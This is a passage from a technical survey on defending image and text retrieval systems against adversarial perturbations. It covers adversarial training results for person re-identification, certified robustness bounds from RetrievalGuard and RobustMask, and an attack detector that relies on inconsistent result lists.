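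On Market-1501, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 8 levels, the results were:

| Training | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| no defence | 78.49 | 0.20 |
| DAS, an earlier defence | 69.79 | 12.70 |
| adversarial training with a label attack | 64.24 | 26.18 |
| adversarial training with a distance attack | 67.20 | 28.38 |
| full method | 68.50 | 31.99 |

The full method more than doubles the score of DAS under attack, but the team's own plain adversarial training already achieves most of that gain, and the additions contribute 3.6 points. The DAS figure comes from another paper, and each of the team's own figures is the best of three runs.

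Training against a label attack worked almost as well here as training against a distance attack. The gap was wider under another attack that moves embeddings, where label-attack training scored 36.32 and distance-attack training scored 45.38. The full method had an mAP of only 6.17 under the first attack on DukeMTMC-reID, whose photographs come from cameras it had not trained on.

How much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to resist attacks depends on the task. *ARIA* (2022) trains a model to find the original of a copied or edited picture, so the correct match is nearly the same image as the query. In a database with two million other pictures, its model, trained with an attack budget of 4 levels, found 91.6% of originals without an attack and 85.1% with one. An earlier model found 80.1% without an attack and 0.0% with one. The two models used different training data, so the newer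 model's higher accuracy without an attack doesn't show that adversarial training improved it.

### What a certificate guarantees for an order

All the figures so far come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result.

*RetrievalGuard* (2022) provides one for the nearest neighbour in image search. The method adds random noise to many copies of the query and averages their embeddings. Such an average can't change abruptly. If the embeddings have length one and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation *s*, a perturbation of total length *r* (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) moves the average by at most 0.8*r*/*s*. Every distance to a stored image changes by no more than that, so the nearest image stays nearest as long as

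$$d_2 - d_1 > 2 \times \frac{0.8\,r}{s}$$

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances to the first and second results. To guarantee only that some positive comes first, the nearest positive and the nearest negative take their places.

The guarantee holds for changes up to a length of 0.094 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.5 and the gap between the two distances is 0.3. Changing all 150,528 values of a colour image by one level gives a length of 1.52, about 16 times as much. This simple bound therefore does not cover the attacks of 1 to 8 levels in the tables above, although the model may well withstand some of them.

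A certificate can guarantee a whole order only if every gap between neighbours in the list is large enough. For the 25 tightly clustered candidates in the discussion of exact orders, at least one gap is 0.0125 or smaller, so the guarantee only covers changing a single colour value by about one level.

For text, *RobustMask* (2025) replaces the noise with random masking, which hides some of the words. Suppose a ranker compares two 100-word documents many times, each time with only ten random words of each visible. If an attacker replaces two words in one document, both are hidden in 81% of the comparisons, and those results stay the same. The share of comparisons that either document wins can therefore change by at most 19 percentage points. A document that won 75% before the attack still wins a majority, whatever the new words are.

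If an attacker replaces 20 words, only about 10% of the copies are unaffected, and the argument provides no guarantee. Showing more words would make the ranking more accurate but expose more copies to the attacker's changes.

### Detecting an attack from the result list

A system can also detect attacks without changing the model, by looking for inconsistent lists. *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (2021) trains a detector on three signs of an attack. An attacked query tends to be farther from its top results than a clean one is. Those results also tend to be farther from each other, because they show different people. Finally, several models given the same query usually return similar lists if the image is clean and different lists if it has been attacked.

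These signs are suited to detecting attacks that only push a query away from its true matches. An attack that copies another image's embedding, like the flower queries of Tolias and colleagues, would produce a close and consistent set of results on the model it targets, so probably only a comparison between models would expose it. That comparison works because perturbations often fail to transfer between models. But an attacker who knows all the models could optimise against them together and add the detector's score to the loss.
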